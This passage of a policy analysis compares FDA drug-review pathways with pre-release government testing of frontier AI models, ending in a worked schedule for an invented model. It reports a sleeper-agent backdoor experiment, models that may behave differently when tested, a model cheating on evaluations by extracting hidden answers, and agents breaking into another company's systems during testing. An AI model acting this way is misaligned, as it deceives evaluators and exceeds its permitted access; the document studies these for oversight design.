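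The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without published evaluations, the public has to rely on developers' accounts of CAISSI's findings, such as Anthropic's report that the centre's researchers praised Fable 5's safeguards.

It is also unclear who controls the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story that cites The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. It was their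 offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry. Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the FDA's voucher pilot is a reason for concern, because outsiders struggled to tell medical reasons from political ones.

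The government's testers also depend on the companies they test. Anthropic has promised the government a "significant" share of its computing power for testing and research, and staff to work with government evaluators. This helps an agency with little money run tests it couldn't otherwise afford. But unlike a drug company paying the FDA's user fees, Anthropic could withdraw its help if it disliked a decision.

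CISA, which helped design the framework, lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. It has since hired more than 200 people and expects over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In September, about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance. A review built around a classified benchmark will probably face the same delay, because new evaluators can't work on the classified parts until they are cleared. Trump has also appointed a new NSA director, General Joshua Rudd, who now has the final say on which models the framework covers.

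### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six tech companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and later White House statements, the companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

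The AI accord had no public timetable until 3 December, when officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

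So the auditors should arrive a month before the minimum standards they will presumably check. They could use that month to comment on the standards, if the companies let them, as the FDA comments on trial plans before the trials begin.

Under the accord, an auditor hired by the company checks whether the company follows its own controls. The accord requires no government decision before a model is released, and it neither speeds up nor replaces government review. It might help a future regulator mainly through the audit records. If auditors spend 2027 documenting how each company monitors its models, a reviewer could read part of that documentation before the next model is finished.

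The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' second deadline.

### What caused the delays

Eighteen days and 13 days are very short by the standards of drug review, but Fable 5 was offline for 18 of the 45 days between its release and that of Opus 5, Anthropic's next model.

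Little of this time seems to have been spent waiting in a queue. Commerce acted on Fable 5 three days after its release, and officials then worked on the problem with Anthropic for more than two weeks. CAISSI was probably testing Anthropic's new safeguards and GPT-5.6 at around the same time, and with so few resources it may have made one company wait for the other. Whether it did can't be checked, because neither the government nor the companies have published the tests' start and end dates.

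Missing evidence explains a few days at most in the case of Fable 5. Anthropic had already said on the evening of 12 June that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Officials were right not to take the company's word for it, but CAISI could have repeated the comparison quickly by giving the same prompts to those models. Building the new classifier also took an unknown amount of time, but that mattered only if officials thought the old safeguards weren't good enough.

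The order of work doesn't explain much either. Government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so they hadn't started late. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI sensibly ran its last two weeks of attacks while the approved customers were using the model. The public waited almost exactly two weeks, so OpenAI may have needed part of the delay anyway, or it may have planned two weeks of tests because it expected to wait that long.

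That leaves the lack of any stated standard, which probably accounts for most of the delay to Fable 5 and much of the delay to GPT-5.6. Nobody had said publicly how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, or what a company had to show to get its model back. Anthropic says that no such standard exists, and it has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score each jailbreak on four questions:

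- How much does it add to what an attacker can already do with other tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because it mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which takes little skill. With an agreed scale and cut-off, officials and the company could have spent the weekend of 13 June arguing about one number instead of negotiating until the end of the month. The companies writing the scale make the products it would be used to judge, so a regulator would want to set the cut-off itself.

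The FDA's faster pathways can't fix this, because they all start from the "substantial evidence" standard, which Congress had already written into law. Breakthrough therapy comes closest, but it only lets FDA staff and the company agree early on how a trial can meet that standard. A 30-day deadline would have made officials decide on Fable 5 by a certain date, but Anthropic still wouldn't have known what to prove.

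A written standard wouldn't always be faster. If it had required a suspension after any jailbreak that produced exploit code, Fable 5 would have stayed offline until the new classifier was ready. Anthropic warns that such a rule would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Officials may hesitate to set a threshold when models improve every few weeks, but they could revise it regularly. Even a strict published rule would have let Anthropic test the model against it before launch.

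The framework finished in August may already contain such a standard. If it does, the largest developers can now prepare for it, and the next suspension might be shorter for them. Developers outside the preview would be in much the same position as Anthropic on 12 June.

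## Proposals to license AI models as drugs are licensed

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" predate the improvised reviews of 2026. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, asked Congress for an FDA-like regime that would weigh risks and benefits before AI systems went into wide use. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval in October 2026. But Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to TechCentral.

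Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist behind the disputed studies of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell describe drug licensing in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) as two powers that strengthen each other. The regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse, companies have a reason to test well, and their results give it grounds for refusing. A drug company also expects to bring more drugs to the same regulator, so it wants to keep a good reputation there. That incentive might be stronger for AI developers, who could submit another model within weeks.

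Carpenter and Ezell think drug-style licensing fits frontier AI badly in several ways, though they don't consider any of the problems impossible to solve.

### What the licence would cover

The FDA licenses a molecule, which stays the same whoever prescribes it, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients. Customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes require a new licence, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about the others. A company that changes a model may also know little about how the original developer trained it.

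Unreleased models can be dangerous too. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug mostly sits on a shelf, but someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model. During testing in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited the attack when he called for slower development, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Drug law requires separate permission before the first human trial. The AI equivalent would be permission to train or test a very large model.

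### Harms without known odds

Drug reviewers know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and what usually happens to the patients. A trial can show how often a particular drug causes it. Nobody has similar figures for how likely an AI model is to help someone shut down a power grid, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against imposing the strictest possible rules just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

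This is a good reason to doubt that an AI regulator could weigh risks against benefits as precisely as the FDA tries to. It is a weaker objection to a simple threshold. Reviewers can see that a model is able to carry out an attack that earlier models could not, and require stronger safeguards, without knowing the odds of a blackout. They would have to accept that the threshold is partly arbitrary.

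A model released in one country can also help an attacker in another, so Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs. A national licence requirement would still delay the most capable models if most of them came from domestic developers, but the protection would shrink as foreign developers caught up.

Enforcement would be hard even within the United States. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI has no comparable workforce. Drug companies also fall short of what the FDA asks. They made 85 commitments to do further studies of the new drugs approved in 2008, and had fulfilled only 26 of them five years after approval. Data centre operators could probably report the training of frontier models because it takes so much computing power, but methods that need less would make training easier to hide.

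### A product that can react to the test

Drug trials often keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug, because people behave differently when they know. The drug itself acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but an AI model may pick up signs in its instructions that it is being tested and behave differently. Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training might produce models that behave well in tests and differently after release.

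In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment is little evidence of how often it would arise by accident. But it shows that a model could pass every test whose prompt gave the year as 2023 and still be unsafe.

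To reduce this problem, evaluators can make tests look like ordinary use, examine the model's internal workings and keep monitoring the model after release. These measures take time, and a regulator in a hurry would be tempted to rely on a standard set of tests, which a model is more likely to recognise.

### Starting with less than a licence

Carpenter and Ezell would have an AI regulator learn in stages, as the FDA did. The 1906 drug law let the government remove harmful medicines from sale but not block them beforehand. Congress required evidence of safety before sale in 1938 and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after pharmacology and statistics had improved. An AI regulator could start by registering models and collecting accident reports, then decide which tests are good enough to justify refusing a license.

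In 2024, the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large AI companies, valued the FDA partly because the agency's approval process makes companies produce information they might not otherwise collect.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a society learning in stages may not be able to recover from the worst accidents and learn from them. They wrote in 2024, when models were far less capable. Evaluators have learned a good deal since then, but they have had much less time than the half-century between the 1906 and 1962 laws.

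### Agreeing the tests during training

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes a licence modelled on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training uses more than a set amount of computing power, and it would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer tells the regulator about the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects. The regulator also verifies the security and safety measures, and can then authorise training.
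2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions for release and the monitoring required afterwards.

This resembles breakthrough therapy designation for drugs, except that every covered model would get the early advice. Permission to train would also cover part of the period when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. With a threshold based on computing power, a developer knows before training starts whether the rules apply. With one based on test scores, as in the June executive order, the developer might find out only a few weeks before release.

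By Salvador's count, American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. But engineers spent many decades learning how aircraft fail, partly from crashes. *Certified Safe* acknowledges serious difficulties in writing a complete list of requirements and in finding experiments that reliably show a model meets them. If the regulator and the developer couldn't agree on the list during training, they would still be arguing afterward, which would delay the release.

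Salvador also worries that developers would use unlicensed models inside their own companies. Internal use is harder to detect than a public release, and a developer may gain more from using a powerful model for its own research than from selling access to it.

### The case against licensing

Libertarian writers, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, opposed an FDA for AI soon after the idea became popular. Carpenter and Ezell write that such critics tend to prefer relying on self-regulation, existing legal duties and lawsuits by people who suffer harm. Developers could then release models without permission but would pay for the damage they caused.

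Liability works best when victims can show which product hurt them and the company can afford to compensate them. Both conditions might hold for a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice. They are less likely to hold for a cyberattack on a hospital, because investigators may never learn which model the attacker used, and a large enough attack could cost more than the developer is worth.

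The critics have a stronger point about delay and competition. A licence would cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and patients waiting for a useful AI tool would get no compensation for the wait. But licensing can coexist with lawsuits. Americans can generally sue the makers of approved drugs, and Carpenter and Ezell note that many fields combine approval with other kinds of regulation. A licence limited to a few of the most capable models would also exempt most small developers.

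### Who could refuse

The heads of the leading AI companies now accept some outside review but disagree about who should have the final say. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would pay for it, and most of its board would be independent technical experts. According to TechCentral, it would test models for hacking, biological weapons and deceptive behaviour, and exempt start-ups and academic systems.

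In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that developers at first share models voluntarily, for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to release a model in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell recommend this kind of staged start. The scheme could stay voluntary, however, because the companies paying for the testing body would have little reason to declare its tests ready. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, says that without penalties the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

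Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the FAA. In an essay published on 10 June, he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four kinds of risk, including hacking and biological weapons, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release. OpenAI also proposed a framework that month, but its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

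Two days after Amodei's essay, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market. Hassabis's plan would have given the company a published test to pass beforehand and an agreed process for repairing flaws found after release. TechCentral points out that the plan would not have removed the government's power to impose export controls. A review before release might not have caught the problem, since government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and Amazon's researchers still found a way around them.

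### Thirty days, or sixty

The American AI Security Act would make government review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, introduced it on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. In June, Gottheimer had complained in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the voluntary executive order "lacks real teeth".

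MeriTalk reports that under the bill, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to share information about its training, their own safety tests and their release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could extend that once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government did not finish in time.

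If Anthropic had submitted Claude Opus 5 on its actual release date and the NSA had used all 60 days, the review would have ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model's successor. Anthropic would presumably have submitted the model earlier and released it later, so the delay would depend on how much of the review overlapped with training.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is a fair argument for involving the NSA in testing hacking abilities. But breaking into foreign networks is also part of the NSA's job, so it may not always want to publish what it finds, and developers would have trouble challenging recommendations based on classified tests.

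The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Gottheimer would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, which should help, but they have no agreed plan for AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several competing efforts, including a rewritten bill from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

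### Lighter rules for low-risk models

Some proposals would save reviewers' time by sending fewer models through the full process. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model licensing bill with a short exemption form for systems unlikely to pose a major security risk, such as fraud-detection software. The form would have helped companies whose products use a lot of computing power for a narrow purpose, but not developers of general-purpose frontier models, whose products can be used in dangerous ways.

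The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with EU law, comes closer to a fast track for frontier models. A company must give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time it releases a model. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report straight away. As with accelerated approval, the model can go on sale before the file is complete, but the regulator doesn't have to approve anything first. A three-week delay is also a large part of a seven-week lead, so the full report might arrive after much of the model's most intensive use.

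The code also relaxes some duties, including testing by outside evaluators, for models that are at least as safe as one the company has already fully assessed. The new model must not introduce different kinds of risk or score meaningfully higher than the older one on quick tests. A smaller, cheaper version or an update that fixes a safeguard could qualify, but a new flagship model rarely would, because companies build flagship models to score higher.

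The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of this shortcut. The FAA certified it as a variant of an older aircraft, although Boeing had added software that could push the nose down automatically. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The American safety record that Salvador cites does not include these deaths. The quick tests in the EU code could miss a similar change in an AI model if they did not measure what made it dangerous.

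### When the reviewer runs out of time

The American AI Security Act and the rules for starting human drug trials both let an applicant go ahead if the regulator does nothing. Other rules make the applicant wait for a decision or don't require one.

| Rule | Time allowed | If the reviewer has not finished |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 to 1962 | 60 days | The company could sell the drug |
| Permission to start human drug trials | 30 days | The trials can start |
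| FDA approval of a new drug today | 6 or 10 months after the filing check | The company has to wait |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days | The developer is free to release the model |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, or 60 if extended | The developer can release the model |
| EU code of practice | Report due at release, or 15 business days later | The model is already on sale |

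Default release can leave a careful regulator short of time, as it did under the 1938 drug law. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress passed the law after a liquid antibiotic containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, but gave the FDA only 60 days to block a new drug before it could be sold. In 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, was not convinced it was safe. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days and ended automatic approval.

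Kelsey was right, but she had to use a technicality to get more time. An NSA evaluator who still had doubts on day 58 would have a similar reason to find a fault in the file or send the developer a long list of recommendations. Default release could therefore lead to more objections, some of them weak, to models that a regulator with another week might have approved.

If applications were approved automatically at a deadline, a regulator could avoid taking responsibility by letting the deadline pass. In the FDA's voucher pilot, senior officials declined to sign some approvals because they doubted that the procedure was legal. If approval had been automatic, nobody would have needed to sign or explain the decision.

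Default release also gives developers a reason to slow the review. A developer that expected a bad result could answer questions late, or send the final weights near the end of the period. It could also submit its model in the same week as its competitors, hoping that the NSA didn't have enough people to test them all. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules under Gottheimer's bill, could prevent some of this by pausing the review period whenever the NSA was waiting for the developer. It couldn't do much if several developers finished their models at the same time without meaning to overload the NSA.

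The main argument for default release is that an agency can otherwise block a product without ever rejecting it. When the FDA missed its goal date for Savara's drug, the company had to wait without a new date, and a model's lead lasts much less time than a drug's patent. Default release would also give the government a reason to hire enough evaluators, but that reason would be weak in a year when Congress was cutting budgets, and the public would bear the risk if the evaluators were never hired.

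A human drug trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. This rule works reasonably well because a first trial is small and the FDA can stop it later. An AI law could similarly allow only a limited release when a review is late, to vetted organisations using the model on the developer's own computers. A general release would wait for a decision, but the regulator would have to publish its reasons for the delay and a new date. A late review should never allow a developer to publish the model's weights, because publication can't be undone.

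## The pathways compared, and a worked schedule for one AI model

The table sets the six drug pathways side by side. The FDA runs all of them except the European rolling review.

| Pathway | What it shortens | When it acts | Who qualifies | What it leaves untouched | Main recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | Queue time and review time, from 10 months to 6 | After the trials | Drugs that would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition, and voucher holders | The data requirement and standard of proof | Approvals bunch at the deadline, with a disputed link to later safety problems |
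| Breakthrough therapy | The trials, through early advice | From the first promising results in patients | Drugs that may be far better than existing treatments | The standard for approval | Senior reviewers' time |
| Rolling submission | Waiting before the application is complete, if reviewers read early | Between the first finished section and the last | Mainly fast track and breakthrough drugs | The data requirement and review clock | 190 to 360 extra staff hours per drug in the FDA's pilot |
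| European rolling review | The review, by changing its sequencing | While the trials are running | Promising COVID-19 vaccines | A final look at the whole file | Assessors taken off other medicines |
| Accelerated approval | The data requirement before the first sale | At approval | Drugs for serious illnesses with a convincing surrogate or early clinical result | The duty to confirm the benefit later | Some drugs stayed on sale for years without a proven benefit |
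| Voucher reviews | Queue time, the filing check and review time | From about 60 days before the full application | Products that officials chose on five broad grounds | The official standard for approval | Rushed checks, overworked staff and suspicion of favouritism |

The pathways that start earlier can save more, with an estimated 20 months for breakthrough designation against four for priority review.

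The clearest harm from accelerated approval has been to patients, while the other pathways have mostly burdened reviewers. That burden is easy to overlook because the hours a reviewer spends on one drug appear in the records only as a slower decision on another.

The FDA could pick easy cases for its real-time cancer reviews and for some of its early vouchers. A regulator that has to review every frontier model can't do this, so its average review would probably save less time than the best drug reviews did.

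Queues matter much more for AI than they did for semaglutide, which spent most of its time in trials. Testing an AI model takes weeks, so a month in the queue could be a quarter of the whole review.

### An invented model

Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March 2027 and needs a regulator's approval to release it. The model and the lengths of its review steps, given in calendar days, are fictional.

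| Step | Days | Does it need the final weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue | 30 | No |
| Security audit | 20 | No |
| Setting up the tests | 15 | Mostly not |
| Capability tests | 20 | Yes |
| Safeguard tests | 15 | Yes |
| Decision | 10 | Yes |

If the regulator does everything in this order after 1 March, the review takes 110 days and Heron comes out on 19 June. That is more than twice as long as a model typically leads Epoch AI's capabilities index.

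If the regulator hires enough people to end the queue, the reviewers do the same work as before, but the review takes 80 days and Heron comes out on 20 May.

If the reviewers also finish the audit and set up the tests before training ends, only 45 days remain, and Heron comes out on 15 April. They still do 80 days of work but have to start on 25 January. This saves time for the developer but not for the regulator. If the developer abandons Heron in February, the reviewers will have wasted several weeks.

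### What has to wait for the final weights

The decision depends on the capability and safeguard tests, which have to wait because further training can make a checkpoint's results out of date.

Setting up the tests is the best step to start early because it can take far longer than running them. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network for its hardest hacking test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, then broke into the network on all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168, so the institute could have run all 12 at once and finished within a few days.

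Heron's 15 days of set-up would therefore be enough to adapt existing tests, but not to build a new one of that difficulty. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to pass its test. When a model passes a regulator's hardest test this early, the regulator needs a new test, and five months is about three times as long as a typical lead.

Evaluators can't finish setting up their tests until they have the model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the interface it had to use lacked a feature that its test software relied on. Each action then used more tokens (the units of text a model processes), so METR raised the limit for each attempt to 32 million, the highest it had ever used. Evaluators should probably expect to spend a day or two on such problems after they get the final weights.

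The capability tests take 20 days mainly because people have to check the results. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR staff then read many failed attempts and found seven problematic tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

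The check made little difference that time, but it made a large one for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement, although it had access to the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards.

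### Letting some customers in first

The regulator could let vetted organisations use Heron on the developer's own computers before the safeguard tests. The capability tests end on day 20, and the regulator decides on a limited release by day 30. Evaluators then attack the safeguards for 15 days, and the regulator takes five more days to decide on general release, which comes on day 50.

The first customers get Heron 15 days earlier than on the 45-day schedule, and everybody else gets it five days later because of the second decision. That is a good trade if the first customers are hospitals that need to find flaws in their software before attackers do, but not if they are just the developer's largest clients.

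Limited releases have been shorter than Heron's 20 days. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved organisations for 13 days. It also released the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations first, but planned to give it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. A stage that short leaves little time to test the safeguards and act on the results.

With more evaluators, the regulator could avoid this trade. One group could test Heron's capabilities while another attacked its safeguards, and the regulator could approve a general release on day 30. The developer would need to have the safeguards ready on the day training ended. If the capability tests found a danger that nobody had planned for, the developer would have to add safeguards and the second group would have to test again.

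### When the weights change

If the developer trains Heron further and replaces the weights on day 10 of the 20-day capability tests, the tests start again and the 45-day schedule becomes 55 days. With a limited release, the first customers wait until day 40 and everybody else until day 60.

Later changes delay the review more. If the developer replaces the weights on day 30, ten days into the safeguard tests, the evaluators have to repeat both sets of tests and the review takes 75 days. A developer that finds a weakness late in the review therefore has a strong reason to fix it with a separate filter instead of more training.

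SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra came close to this situation. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, evaluators ask a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them.

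On 6 November, 11 days after SecureBio got access, OpenAI supplied updated versions. The one with the filters off now refused every request. SecureBio describes all the versions it tested as the same checkpoint with different safeguards, so it did not have to restart the capability tests. It finished its report a week after the update, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The filters had always blocked the requests in the versions meant for the public, so ordinary users were probably never at much risk. But someone who got around the filters would have faced few other safeguards. The early report gave OpenAI time to fix this, which is a good reason to ask evaluators for preliminary findings within days.

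### Two models and one team

Suppose a second developer finishes a model called Plover on the same day as Heron, and the regulator has one team. Even if the team has done all the early work for both, Plover has to wait until the team finishes with Heron, so its review ends on day 90. If separate officials make the decisions, the testers can start on Plover on day 35, and its review ends on day 80. Either way, Plover waits in a queue again, even though no official is working slowly.

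The early work would also compete for the same people. One team would need 70 days to do an audit and set-up for both models, so it would have to start on 21 December to finish by 1 March.

The order matters if one model needs a shorter review. If Plover is an upgrade that takes 25 days to review and Heron takes 45, the regulator could review Plover first and finish it on day 25 and Heron on day 70. If it started with Heron, it would finish Heron on day 45 and Plover on day 70. Both orders end on day 70, but reviewing Plover first cuts the average wait from 57.5 days to 47.5. Developers would then have a reason to call every model an upgrade, so the regulator would have to check the claim before it changed the order.

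Clashes like this are likely. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American developers now give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, early access. If each finished four models a year, a model would arrive about every 18 days. At 80 days of work per model, CAISI would need at least five teams, even without allowing for holidays or two models arriving together. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it hasn't said how long they took.

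OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day, 22 September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that US officials had asked to test new models before the UK AI Security Institute did. If two governments each need 35 days for Heron's tests, testing one after the other would take 70 days. Testing at the same time would take 35, but the developer would have to answer two sets of questions at once. Reports at the time suggested that the UK institute would get no access to the new models, and it had already missed the chance to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release.

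### Reviewing an upgrade

Suppose the developer trains Heron a little more and wants to release the result as Heron 2. The regulator already knows the developer's security and has working tests, so it could base its review on what has changed. A 5-day capability retest, the full 15 days of safeguard tests and a 5-day decision would take 25 days. If the retest puts Heron 2 close to a threshold, the evaluators run the other 15 days of capability tests and the review takes the usual 45 days.

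The regulator should not also shorten the safeguard tests. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities compared with GPT-6 Astra and no distinct jump, so evaluators might have concluded from a quick capability retest that little had changed. The drop in refusals appeared only when SecureBio tested for it.

METR did something similar to the capability part when it treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an upgrade of GPT-5 and checked whether it broke the earlier trend. It found a time horizon slightly above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and concluded that the risks it had examined were still low. The work took two weeks, compared with three for GPT-5.

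That conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's assurances, including that training had not suppressed the relevant abilities and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR listed these assurances and said it had not verified them. A regulator would want the power to inspect training records, because a false assurance about what changed could make the whole approach fail.

The same method could shorten the review of a new model. Evaluators could run the full 20 days of capability tests on a late checkpoint of Heron, then spend five days retesting the final weights. With 15 days of safeguard tests and 10 days to decide, the review would end on day 30. Evaluators would do only five more days of work, but they would have to start around the turn of the year. If the retest gave unexpected results, they would have to return to the 45-day schedule.

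### Thirty days or sixty

The table compares the schedules with the 30 days in both the June executive order and the American AI Security Act, and with the 60 days the bill allows after an extension. The count starts on the day the final weights exist.

| Schedule | First access | General release | Done in 30 days? | Done in 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in sequence | Day 110 | Day 110 | No | No |
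| No queue | Day 80 | Day 80 | No | No |
| Audit and set-up during training | Day 45 | Day 45 | No | Yes |
| Two groups testing side by side | Day 30 | Day 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Limited release first | Day 30 | Day 50 | First access only | Yes |
| 45-day schedule, new weights on day 10 | Day 55 | Day 55 | No | Yes |
| Limited release, new weights on day 10 | Day 40 | Day 60 | No | Yes, with no time to spare |
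| Second of two models, one team | Day 90 | Day 90 | No | No |
| Upgrade reviewed by what has changed | Day 25 | Day 25 | Yes | Yes |

Thirty days is barely enough for a first release to trusted partners, even when the reviewers have done all the early work. One change of weights or one late answer from the developer would push the review past the deadline. A 60-day limit leaves 15 days to spare on the 45-day schedule, so reviewers could still finish on time if the weights changed by day 15.

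On the 45-day schedule with a 30-day limit, the bill would allow Heron's release by default after its evaluators had finished the capability tests and ten days of safeguard tests, but before anyone had made a decision. Plover would be tested even less. Because the two companies finished training together, the same evaluators would spend the first 45 days on Heron. Even if Plover's limit were extended to 60 days, they would have time for only 15 days of capability tests and no safeguard tests.

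### How long evaluators have actually had

Twenty days for capability tests is longer than most outside evaluators get. The blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, but the list quotes the original reports. The table gives the clearest cases and adds two from late 2026.

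| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
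| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report |

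The median is eight days. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5, about the same as Heron's 20 days, and received access four weeks before the release. Many evaluations have no published dates, so the typical period could be longer or shorter.

Anthropic says US government testers had one week each to test Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Later testing periods may stay secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that under the framework the White House finished in August, neither the developer nor the government has to publish results or even confirm that a review took place.

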